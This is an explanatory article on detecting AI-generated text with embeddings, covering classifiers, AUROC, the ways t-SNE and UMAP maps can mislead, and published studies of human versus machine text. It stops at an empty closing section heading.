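# Detecting AI-generated text with embeddings: classifiers, t-SNE maps and the prompt problem

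## Text embeddings and the detectors built on them

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Training places the embeddings of similar texts close together, which makes them useful for searching, sorting and classifying documents. Once language models could write fluent essays, news stories and reviews, researchers also used embeddings to test whether text that a language model produced (machine text) is separated from text that a person wrote (human text).

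Some researchers reduce each text's embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, to two coordinates and plot the results to see whether human and machine texts form separate clusters. They usually use t-SNE, a method that keeps near neighbours near. Others train a small classifier on the full embeddings and measure how well it tells the two kinds of text apart. Both approaches often find a clear separation. It may come from authorship or from another difference between the two sets of texts, such as their topics, their sources or the prompts behind the machine text. Much of the argument over these detectors is about which of these is the cause.

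### From a document to a list of numbers

The network that produces an embedding is called an encoder. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. BERT, a 2018 encoder that many later ones are based on, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, and its base version uses vectors of 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in that version. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, so "bank" gets a different vector in a text about rivers than in a text about loans.

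This leaves one vector per token, and a classifier needs one per document. Pooling does the reduction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, write it as a weighted sum,

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. Mean pooling gives every token the weight $1/n$. First-token pooling puts all the weight on a special marker at the start of the text, which works for encoders like BERT because there every token can attend to every other. In the large language models that generate text, each token attends only to the tokens before it. Only the final token's vector can then draw on the whole document, so last-token pooling is the usual choice.

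Max pooling, which does not fit the formula, keeps the largest value across tokens at each position of the vector. If a position is 0.9 for one token and 0 for nine others, mean pooling gives 0.09 and max pooling gives 0.9.

No pooling rule works best in every case. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looked for environmental, social and governance themes in text, reports the best results from last-token pooling on the environmental task and from max pooling on the other two. Mean pooling performed best in *EmbeddingGemma* (2025). *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that the quality of last-token embeddings drops sharply as texts get longer. This matters for detection because machine answers are often longer than human ones, and a length-sensitive pooling rule can encode that difference in the embedding.

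Many encoders also accept no more than 512 tokens. A longer document can be truncated, or split into chunks whose embeddings are averaged. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) reran an earlier multilingual comparison with both methods in *STEB*, a benchmark for embeddings of writing style. One model came first with truncation, and two different models came first with chunking.

### What "close" means

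The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, two made-up texts might have the three-dimensional embeddings A = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) and B = (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.29. Dividing 0.29 by the product of the vectors' lengths, which are about 0.67 and 0.68, gives a cosine similarity of about 0.64.

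Whether 0.64 means "same subject" or "same author" depends on the encoder's training. Detection studies draw their vectors from three sources.

Sentence encoders learn to represent meaning, and *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) showed why they need their own training. Averaging BERT's token vectors gave cosine similarities that had a rank correlation of only 0.55 with human ratings of sentence similarity, compared with 0.61 for an average of older word vectors. Training on about a million sentence pairs, labelled by whether one sentence entailed or contradicted the other, raised the correlation to 0.75. Most current encoders instead use contrastive training, which moves a text's embedding closer to that of a matching text, such as the answer to a question, and further from those of texts that don't match.

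A style embedding is trained in much the same way, but each text is typically paired with another by the same author. In one STEB test, a model must find other texts by a given author in a large pool. LUAR-CRUD, a style embedding, scored 77.6 out of 100, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the top models on the standard benchmark for meaning, scored 35.2.

Hidden states, the numbers a language model computes at each layer while it reads a text, can be used without any embedding training. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token's hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, at every layer of Llama-3-8B. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

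General-purpose encoders can also do surprisingly well without any embedding training. DeBERTa-v3-large scored highest of the 40 models in STEB's standard test of machine-text detection, ahead of the style embeddings. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute this to its original training, which partly involved spotting words that another network had swapped into a text, a small version of the detection task.

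A meaning encoder with low cosine-based scores may still be useful for detecting AI-generated text. Cosine similarity combines all dimensions into one number, but a classifier can give a heavy weight to one direction that barely affects the cosine.

### The usual pipeline

The first step is to collect human and machine texts, and most of the problems start there. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) built one of their two collections from 15,000 questions on a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations. People had already answered the questions, and the researchers had Mistral-7B, an open language model, answer them again. The generator (the model that wrote the machine texts) is Mistral-7B, and the domain (the kind of text) is informal explanation. The prompt condition is everything about how they got the answers: the question inside Mistral's instruction template,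 a temperature (randomness setting) of 0.7, and a cap of 150 new tokens.

Each of those settings can affect the text. An answer that hits the cap may stop mid-sentence, and a classifier that had only learned to spot unfinished sentences would look like a Mistral detector. A confound is anything besides authorship that differs between the classes and could explain their separation. Length is the best known, and Baidya and colleagues controlled for it by matching each human answer to a machine answer within 20% of its word count.

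Formatting differences between human and machine texts are harder to notice. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of scientific documents. In several, the human texts still had the line breaks of their source PDFs, while each machine text was a single block. Four formatting features alone separated the classes with a score of 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers re-wrapped the lines of machine-written abstracts without changing a word, 20–27% of a public detector's correct decisions became wrong.

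Baidya and colleagues then embedded every text with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence encoder that returns 384 numbers. They did not train the encoder further on the detection task, so the embeddings are called frozen. After embedding, some researchers reduce the dimensions with PCA, a linear projection onto the directions in which the data vary most. Quaremba and colleagues reduce 4,096 numbers to 100 at each layer and report almost the same performance without the reduction, so in their case PCA is convenient but does not create the separation between human and AI text.

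The third step fits a classifier. Logistic regression, the simplest common one, learns a weight for each position in the embedding and one constant, and turns a text's embedding into a score between 0 and 1:

$$z = w \cdot x + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose training produced the weights w = (2, −1, 3) and the constant b = −1. For text A above, z = 2(0.5) − 1(0.2) + 3(0.4) − 1 = 1.0, and p is about 0.73. For text B, z = 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = −0.5, and p is about 0.38. The classifier rates A as probably machine text and B as probably human.

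Training chooses the weights that minimise a total penalty, which grows most for confident mistakes. A machine text adds −ln p to the total and a human text adds −ln(1 − p), so text A adds 0.31 if a machine wrote it and 1.31 if a person did. A further penalty on large weights makes the classifier less likely to rely too heavily on quirks of a few training texts.

The points where z = 0 form a flat surface through the embedding space, with text predicted to be machine-written on one side and human-written on the other. A linear probe is a classifier with one flat boundary on top of frozen embeddings. Quaremba and colleagues scale the weight vector to length 1, leave out the constant, and score a new text by how far its hidden state lies along that vector. Within one layer, this ranks texts in the same order as z. They then average the scores across layers.

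A support vector machine draws the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. The basic version's boundary is also flat, but Baidya and colleagues used a version whose boundary can curve. Curved boundaries don't always help. Quaremba and colleagues found that neural-network classifiers trained on hidden states got worse as they became more nonlinear, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text.

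The last two steps are to choose a threshold score, above which a text counts as machine-generated, and to test the classifier on texts that were not used in training. The same classifier flags text A at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

Other detectors depart from this pipeline. Word-probability detectors need no labelled examples and measure how predictable each word is to a language model. One such measure is perplexity, which rises as words become less predictable. In Baidya and colleagues' data, the median perplexity under GPT-2 was 44 for human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's. Fully fine-tuned classifiers adjust the encoder itself, which has about 110 million parameters for BERT, while logistic regression on a 384-number embedding adjusts only 385.

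### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector gives three machine texts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human texts scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches two machine texts and wrongly flags one human text. Its false positive rate, the share of human texts that it flags, is 1/3. Its accuracy, the share of all texts that it labels correctly, is 4/6. Raising the threshold to 0.65 lowers the false positive rate to 0 and raises the accuracy to 5/6.

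AUROC is the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human text, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The six texts make nine pairs of one machine text and one human text. The machine text scores higher in every pair except the one where it scores 0.4 and the human text scores 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of machine texts caught against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under this curve equals the chance defined above.

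Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, explains that accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the proportions of human and machine text in the sample. For example, a detector that correctly identifies 99% of machine texts but only 60% of human ones has an accuracy of about 80% on an even mix and 95% when nine-tenths of the texts are machine-generated.

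AUROC includes thresholds that nobody would use in its average, so *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) counts only the part of the curve where the false positive rate is at most 1%.

The reliability of these scores depends on the test set. Using frozen embeddings, Baidya and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.992 for a support vector machine trained and tested on Llama-2-13B's answers. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, got 1.000 on TinyLlama's answers. The perfect score is somewhat suspect because they describe separate training and test portions for the human texts in this test but not for the machine texts, and a random forest can easily score perfectly on texts it was trained on.

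### Two collections, or one document

*A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) defines detection as a function that takes one text and returns 1 for machine or 0 for human. A detector can fail almost completely at this task even when a collection of machine texts differs on average from a collection of human texts.

Suppose human texts' scores follow a bell curve, and machine texts' scores follow the same curve shifted up by a fifth of a standard deviation. With 5,000 texts of each kind, the gap between the two averages is ten times its standard error, which leaves no reasonable doubt that the collections differ. But a random machine text outscores a random human text only about 56% of the time, so the score is little better than a coin toss for judging a single essay.

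The shift must be about 2.3 standard deviations for the AUROC to reach 0.95. Even then, a threshold that flags 1% of human texts catches only half of the machine texts.

Sameni points out that measures such as AUROC are aggregates over a population and give little information about particular cases or subgroups. A detector with a high AUROC on a mixed collection of student writing could still fail on the lab reports in it.

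## What a two-dimensional map can and cannot show

Reducing an embedding of 384 or 4,096 numbers to two coordinates throws away most of the information, and methods differ in what they keep. A gap between human and machine texts therefore means different things in different kinds of plot.

### PCA

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that has the most remaining variance, and so on. A PCA plot shows each text's position along the first two directions. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) write in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that the earliest PCA plot they could find is from 1960 and shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles.

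PCA is an orthogonal projection, so it can bring two points closer together but never move them further apart. If a gap separates human and machine texts in a PCA plot, they are at least that far apart in the full embedding. Overlap in the plot does not show that the texts are inseparable, because they may differ along a direction with little variance, which a linear probe could still find.

### How t-SNE draws a map

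Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, set out to keep near neighbours near, even at the cost of other distances. Their algorithm first turns the distances between embeddings into probabilities. For texts $i$ and $j$ with embeddings $x_i$ and $x_j$,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

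The top of the fraction is a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on text $i$, so nearby texts get large values and distant ones get values near 0. The bottom makes the probabilities for text $i$ add up to 1.

The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ sets the width of the bell curve, and each text has its own. The user chooses a single number for the whole data set, the t-SNE perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that produces it. The definition is

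$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

If text $i$ divides its probability evenly among 30 neighbours, its perplexity is 30, so perplexity is a rough count of the neighbours that matter. (Some detectors use language-model perplexity, which is a different quantity.) Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values. The bell curve is narrower for texts in more crowded regions.

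The algorithm then averages the two directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of texts. This gives every text a total probability of at least $1/2n$, so even an isolated text influences the map.

Next, t-SNE places a point $y_i$ in the plane for each text and computes a second set of probabilities from the distances between these points:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

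This formula uses a Student t-distribution (the "t" in t-SNE), which has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room for high-dimensional data. In ten dimensions, for example, 11 points can all be the same distance apart, which is impossible in two. If the map used a Gaussian, points at moderate distances would crowd together in the middle.

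Heavy tails solve this by stretching the larger distances. A Gaussian similarity of $e^{-d^2}$ falls to 0.1 at a distance of about 1.5 and to 0.01 at about 2.1. The t-distribution's $1/(1+d^2)$ falls to 0.1 at a distance of 3 and to 0.01 at about 10. So a modest difference in similarity can become a wide gap on the map.

The last step moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as well as possible. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

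$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

This cost function heavily penalizes drawing two true neighbours far apart, because $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ is small. It penalizes drawing two unrelated texts side by side only slightly, because $p_{ij}$ multiplies the whole term and is close to 0.

The original algorithm minimises the cost function by starting from small random positions and moving the points step by step. Two points attract each other if they are too far apart in the map and repel each other if they are too close. Implementations usually multiply the attraction by a constant in the early steps. This "early exaggeration" helps groups to form. The cost function has many local minima, so different starting positions can produce different maps.

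UMAP, a popular 2018 alternative to t-SNE, also works from near neighbours. It links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and arranges the points in the plane to match that network, using cross-entropy to measure the mismatch. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites a result that varying the exaggeration in t-SNE gives a range of maps that includes UMAP's. UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE does, so its clusters usually look tighter.

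### The same map from strong and weak clusters

t-SNE uses only the probabilities $p_{ij}$, so any change to the data that doesn't affect them doesn't affect the map. Adding the same constant to every squared distance is one such change.

Take two human texts and two machine texts. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between texts of the same kind and 2 between texts of different kinds, and suppose $2\sigma_i^2 = 1$. For either human text, the other human text has weight $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ and each machine text has weight $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives probabilities of 0.576 for the other human text and 0.212 for each machine text.

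Now add 100 to every squared distance, so that they become 101 and 102. The weights are now $e^{-101}$ and $e^{-102}$, which are tiny, but each is just the old weight multiplied by $e^{-100}$. The sum on the bottom of the fraction shrinks by the same factor, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{-101}}{e^{-101} + 2e^{-102}} = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + 2e^{-2}} \approx 0.576.$$

The perplexity is also unchanged, at about 2.65, so the search for $\sigma_i$ stops at the same value. t-SNE draws the same map if it starts from the same positions.

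The two data sets are nevertheless very different. One way to measure this is the silhouette score, which compares a text's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the nearest other group, $b$. The score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, averaged over all texts. It is close to 1 for tight groups that are far apart and close to 0 for groups that are barely separated.

| | Squared distances 1 and 2 | Squared distances 101 and 102 |
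|---|---|---|
| Distance within a group | 1.00 | 10.05 |
| Distance between groups | 1.41 | 10.10 |
| Silhouette score | 0.29 | 0.005 |
| Probability of the same-kind neighbour | 0.576 | 0.576 |

In the first data set, a text of the other kind is 41% further away than a text of the same kind, compared with 0.5% in the second.

Adding one coordinate per text can increase every squared distance by the same amount. If each text has its own coordinate, equal to $\sqrt{50}$ for that text and 0 for all the others, then any two texts differ by $\sqrt{50}$ in two of the new coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. Real documents resemble this to the extent that each has content it shares with no other document in the collection.

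The groups in the second data set are real, since each text's nearest neighbour is still of its own kind and a flat boundary could still separate the two kinds. But the map does not show how small the difference between the groups is compared with the ordinary distance between any two texts. Two separate clusters on a t-SNE map are therefore weak evidence that machine text lies far from human text, though they may reflect a small, consistent difference that a classifier could use.

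### False clusters, hidden clusters and outliers

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) used this cancellation to prove a series of theorems in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. In the other direction, Linderman and Steinerberger, and separately Arora, Hu and Kothari, had already proved that t-SNE draws well-separated clusters if the data contain round, well-separated clusters. Those results leave open whether clusters on the map imply clusters in the data.

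Bergam and colleagues prove that the strength of the clustering in the original data cannot be recovered from a t-SNE map. For any data set divided into groups and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is a second data set whose silhouette score is the first one's multiplied by that fraction, and both have exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. As a corollary, a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

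To build such an "impostor", they shrink all the squared distances by a large factor, which has no effect on t-SNE because $\sigma_i$ shrinks to match. They then add 1 to each and compute coordinates that give these squared distances. They tried this on measurements of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The impostor's map was nearly indistinguishable from the original's, although the clusters in the impostor data were far weaker. The order of the distances was the same in both datasets, so each cell kept its nearest neighbours.

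Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE. PCA discards some of the added coordinates, so the cancellation is no longer exact. In a test on 1,000 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found data sets that had similar maps even though their clusters differed greatly in strength.

Another theorem shows that tiny changes to the data can greatly change a t-SNE map. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, however different, there are two data sets that produce them and whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. To illustrate this, Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart. Changing the squared distances by at most about 1% gave very different maps.

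Embeddings are at some risk here, since distances in high-dimensional data tend to become nearly equal. But the theorem establishes only that such changes exist, and does not estimate how often ordinary noise would rearrange a map. Bergam and colleagues chose their changes deliberately. They also acknowledge that ignoring a constant shared by all the distances has a benefit. When they sampled two clouds of points in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the dimensions increased, but t-SNE still showed the two groups.

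A t-SNE map can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clean groups. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the two groups disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

A single point can do this because of the geometry of high dimensions. If many points lie at a distance of 1 from each other, their centre is only about 0.71 from each of them. A point at the centre is then every other point's nearest neighbour and takes a large share of each point's probability. The corresponding theorem uses a t-SNE perplexity of 1, where the nearest neighbour takes all of it. In the theorem, t-SNE cannot distinguish a data set with no clusters from one with a silhouette score of 0.42 after one central point is added to each.

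The same weakness appeared in text embeddings. Bergam and colleagues embedded 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics with RoBERTa, an encoder related to BERT, and added 220 artificial points between the topic groups. The added points halved the articles' silhouette score on the map. The researchers designed these points to damage the map, so the experiment shows that the maps are fragile, but not that ordinary collections contain such points.

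By contrast, when the team added 1,100 distant outliers to the BBC articles, the topic clusters on the map stayed intact, because t-SNE absorbed the outliers into the general layout. Their last theorem limits how far out a point can appear. They measure an outlier by the width of the empty gap between it and the remaining points, divided by the greatest distance between any two of those points. In a finished t-SNE map, this ratio cannot be much above 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the data. The $1/2n$ minimum in the algorithm keeps every point somewhat attracted to the others, so a point placed too far out moves back in.

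On real and synthetic data, the value on the map seldom exceeded 0.2. In one test with 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA separated most of the fraudulent records from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them together.

Switching to UMAP doesn't avoid these problems. In Bergam and colleagues' experiments, UMAP produced similar maps for the cell data and its impostor, and it was just as unstable when all distances were nearly equal. A single central point did less damage than with t-SNE, but UMAP often placed distant outliers deep inside clusters. These results come from experiments rather than proofs, because the exact cancellation does not hold for UMAP.

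### Size, distance and noise

The theorems describe what can happen in principle. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) had already used small artificial data sets with known structure to show several of the practical problems.

In one example, one cluster was ten times as spread out as the other, but the two looked about the same size on the t-SNE map. This happens because t-SNE uses a separate $\sigma_i$ for each point, which expands dense regions and contracts sparse ones. If a model's texts were all much alike while human texts varied widely, a t-SNE map could still show two clusters of similar size, and a reader could not tell from the map that the model's texts were more uniform.

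The distance between clusters on a t-SNE map is similarly unreliable. Wattenberg and colleagues drew three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50, the map showed this difference well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried worked. The right perplexity thus depends on the number of points, and in real data it might differ from one cluster to the next.

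In their most worrying example, they sampled 500 points from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions, so there were no real clusters to find. At a perplexity of 2, the map showed dramatic clumps. At 30, the points spread out almost evenly, which is a fair picture of such a cloud. Random data can therefore produce false clusters, but in this case only at a perplexity below the usual range.

A t-SNE map also depends on where the algorithm starts and when it stops. Stopping too early produced pinched shapes. In five runs on points along a knotted loop, a perplexity of 2 gave a circle twice and broken shapes three times, while a perplexity of 50 gave the same picture every time.

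### Why the misreadings persist

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers on interactive data analysis that used two-dimensional maps. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. The researchers sorted the uses into seven tasks and judged which methods suit each one, based on earlier benchmarks and user studies. They rated t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. For comparing distances or densities, they recommended PCA or multidimensional scaling, a method designed to preserve the distances between all points.

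They also recommended PCA or multidimensional scaling for judging how well labelled classes separate, which is the task when a plot shows human texts in one colour and machine texts in another. They said t-SNE and UMAP can show how much two classes mix but exaggerate the distance between the classes.

Their rating for outliers conflicts with Bergam and colleagues' results. The rating relies partly on a user study in which people found outliers more easily with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. The two findings may concern different kinds of outlier. A point slightly outside every cluster can be easy to see on a t-SNE map, but t-SNE pulls very distant points in toward the others. Bergam and colleagues' fraud example is a good reason to check t-SNE's results before relying on them to find outliers.

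The review found that 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. To find out why, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use these maps. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four of the 12 did so without understanding what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticize another method, and two had asked ChatGPT which method to use. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight specialists. Some blamed the convenience of the standard software, and two suggested that people prefer pictures with clear clusters.

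Jeon and colleagues judged each paper mainly by its method because almost none of the papers reported their settings, so some of the t-SNE maps they counted as misuse may have been better than the rating implies. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business for *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* and found that misinterpretation was common outside computer science too.

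Choosing settings by how the map looks is a particular danger with maps of human and machine text. Someone who tries ten perplexities and publishes the map with the cleanest gap between the two has used the labels to choose it, so the gap is partly a result of the search.

Some critics would abandon such maps. De Bodt and colleagues defend them as a way to find things nobody thought to look for, such as duplicated samples, wrong labels or a cluster of retracted papers among scientific abstracts. They add that researchers should then test whatever the map suggests by other means. On that view, a map of human and machine texts can help researchers start looking for confounds, but they should not rely on it alone to decide who or what wrote a text.

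### Checks that help

The easiest check is to run t-SNE several times, with different random starting positions and several perplexities, and show all the maps. Clusters that appear in only some of them are probably products of the algorithm. Jeon and colleagues also cite research recommending PCA positions as the starting point instead of random ones, because the starting positions strongly affect how faithful the map is.

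Rerunning t-SNE doesn't solve the constant-shift problem, though, because the data set with squared distances of 101 and 102 gives the same map as its strongly clustered counterpart for every random start and perplexity.

A PCA plot beside the t-SNE map helps, especially if it reports the share of variance each direction accounts for. Suppose the two data sets in the table each had 500 texts of each kind, with the same distances as before. The first PCA direction would separate the two kinds in both data sets, but it would account for 33% of the variance with squared distances of 1 and 2, and 0.6% with 101 and 102.

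The most direct check is to measure the separation in the original embedding space rather than on the map. The silhouette score on the full embeddings distinguishes the two data sets, at 0.29 for one and 0.005 for the other. Counting how many of each text's nearest neighbours share its label does not distinguish them, because adding a constant does not change the order of the distances.

Detection can still be possible when the silhouette score is low. In the weaker data set, a difference of half a percent in distance lies along a single consistent direction, which a linear probe could learn from enough training texts. Testing whether such a probe works on new texts requires held-out data, which a t-SNE map does not use.

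## Published maps and distance measurements of human and machine text

Some published maps of human and machine text use an encoder fine-tuned on the labels, others use a frozen encoder, and some papers include both kinds. Fine-tuning pushes the embeddings of the classes apart, so a map drawn afterwards mainly shows how well the training worked. A map of frozen embeddings is better evidence that the texts already differed.

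### Maps drawn after training on the labels

Diwan, Chakravorty and Shafiq (2021), in *Fingerprinting Fine-tuned Language Models in the Wild*, studied a Reddit forum whose users are all bots. Each of the 108 bots is a copy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned on 500,000 posts and comments from one other forum, such as r/science or r/wallstreetbets. The bots reply to one another, so the prompt for each comment is the comment before it.

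One study tried to identify which bot had written a comment. It embedded the comments with RoBERTa and GPT-2, each both frozen and fine-tuned on the bot labels, and drew t-SNE maps for some of the bots. The fine-tuned embeddings formed tight, separate clusters. The frozen ones formed looser clusters, and the r/wallstreetbets bot, the most distinct after fine-tuning, did not stand out.

These maps contain no human text, so they cannot show whether machine text differs from it. Each bot also writes about its own subject, and Diwan and colleagues describe the clusters as following the topic of the original forum. Features based on word probabilities, which carry little information about topic, identified the right bot less than 7% of the time.

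The maps also make fine-tuning look more helpful than it was. A classifier on the fine-tuned RoBERTa embeddings picked the right bot for 44% of test comments, compared with 35% for the best classifier on frozen embeddings and about 1% for random guessing. The frozen embeddings already contained most of the information that identifies the bot, although their map looked much messier.

In one task at SemEval-2024, a language analysis competition, entrants had to decide whether a text came from a person or from one of five generators: ChatGPT, Cohere, Dolly, BLOOMz and Davinci, an OpenAI model slightly older than ChatGPT. Li, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2024), in *Team MLab at SemEval-2024 Task 8*, fine-tuned the encoder DeBERTa on the labelled training texts. They then drew PCA and t-SNE maps of its embeddings of the 18,000 human and machine test texts, and concluded that the model placed the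 sources in distinct clusters, except for Davinci, whose texts were scattered among the others.

The classifier separated the same texts less cleanly. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% on validation texts to 82.7% on the test texts, and it attributed 31% of the human test texts to a generator. Li and colleagues suggest that Davinci's texts were scattered because later models had learned from its output, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that other settings might have produced a different map. They ran t-SNE for 300 steps, while the default in the widely used scikit-learn library is 1,000.

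### Maps of frozen embeddings

Bethany, Wherry and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering Textual Authenticity*, drew maps both before and after training on labels. They used a frozen Flan-T5-XL encoder, which represents each text as 2,048 numbers. The texts came from M4, a public collection with the same five generators as the SemEval task and five domains: Wikipedia, Reddit answers, WikiHow guides, peer reviews and scientific abstracts. Each prompt used a human text's title, question or abstract. For example, the Wikipedia prompt asked for an article with a given title and at least 250 words.

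Their first t-SNE map showed Wikipedia texts from people and from a single machine source that they do not name. The two groups separated somewhat but overlapped considerably. The second map covered several domains and all five generators, and the sources were much harder to tell apart.

The body of the paper calls the first map "encouraging" because the encoder had never been trained to detect machine text. According to the abstract, however, the maps show that the embeddings "cannot reliably distinguish" human from machine text. Both descriptions can be true, because partial separation is a good reason to train a classifier but isn't enough to detect machine text reliably.

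Bethany and colleagues trained a classifier, T5LLMCipher, that keeps the encoder frozen and adds a six-layer network on top. The network learns to label each text as human or as the output of one of the five generators, and any generator label counts as "machine". When they drew t-SNE maps from one of the network's last layers, human text and each generator's text formed separate, clear clusters because the network had been trained on those labels.

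To see whether the separation held for other generators, they tested T5LLMCipher on three collections of machine-written articles and one of comments by a Reddit bot. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of machine texts it catches and the share of its flags that are correct, averaged 73.3 out of 100. The best competing detector that they trained on the same data scored 65.5, so the 11.9% improvement in the abstract is relative.

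These collections contain equal numbers of human and machine texts, so a detector that flagged everything would score 66.7. T5LLMCipher scored below that on two of the four collections. A simpler classifier, which labelled each text by a vote of its five nearest neighbours in the frozen embeddings, averaged 45.6. The information it used is similar to what a t-SNE map shows.

### What the main directions of variation represent

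In *Understanding generative AI content with embedding models*, Vargas, Cannon and colleagues (2024) used PCA plots to examine what each direction in frozen embeddings corresponds to. They embedded each text by averaging Mistral-7B's last-layer token vectors into 4,096 numbers. They also applied linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the directions that best separate the classes, and measured its accuracy on held-out texts.

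One collection contains 200 scientific abstracts from each of five fields and an abstract that Llama-2 70B wrote for each title, so the human and machine texts are matched by topic. The first three PCA directions separated physics, computer science and biology from the rest. Authorship appeared only in the fourth, where it accounted for 79% of the variation. The usual two-dimensional PCA plot would therefore have shown the topics but not authorship, although linear discriminant analysis told human and machine text apart with 99.9% accuracy.

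Among 816 economics abstracts from one broad field, whether a human or Llama wrote the abstract was the main source of variation and accounted for 82% of the first direction. But Llama's abstracts were considerably longer than the human ones, and whether an abstract had fewer than 1,500 characters accounted for 57% of the same direction by itself. Part of the gap on this plot may therefore come from a difference in length that a different prompt could have removed.

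Formatting played a similar role in a third collection, of answers by people and three language models to 11,704 Stack Exchange questions. The proportion of special characters in an answer accounted for 55% of the variation along the first direction. Linear discriminant analysis distinguished the human answers from each model's with at least 98% accuracy, but Vargas and colleagues did not test how accurate it would be if all the answers had the same formatting.

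The result also depended on the encoder. When there were four possible sources (people and the three models), accuracy was 91% with Mistral-7B and about 70% with two encoders trained specifically to produce embeddings.

Human and machine translations were almost indistinguishable. The team compared human translations of United Nations documents with machine translations of the same passages, most of them a sentence or shorter. Accuracy was 54–57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers think a short text with fixed content leaves little room for a model's output to differ recognizably from a human's.

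Vargas and colleagues conclude that real and AI-generated data are intrinsically separable, and call the traces a generator leaves "generative DNA". Their own experiments are a reason for caution about that phrase. Two public collections of cat photographs, all of them real, separated clearly along the first PCA direction of an image encoder. The embeddings also separated abstracts Llama had written under two different prompts. Frozen embeddings pick up many kinds of differences between sources, including authorship.

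### Stories that start from the same prompt

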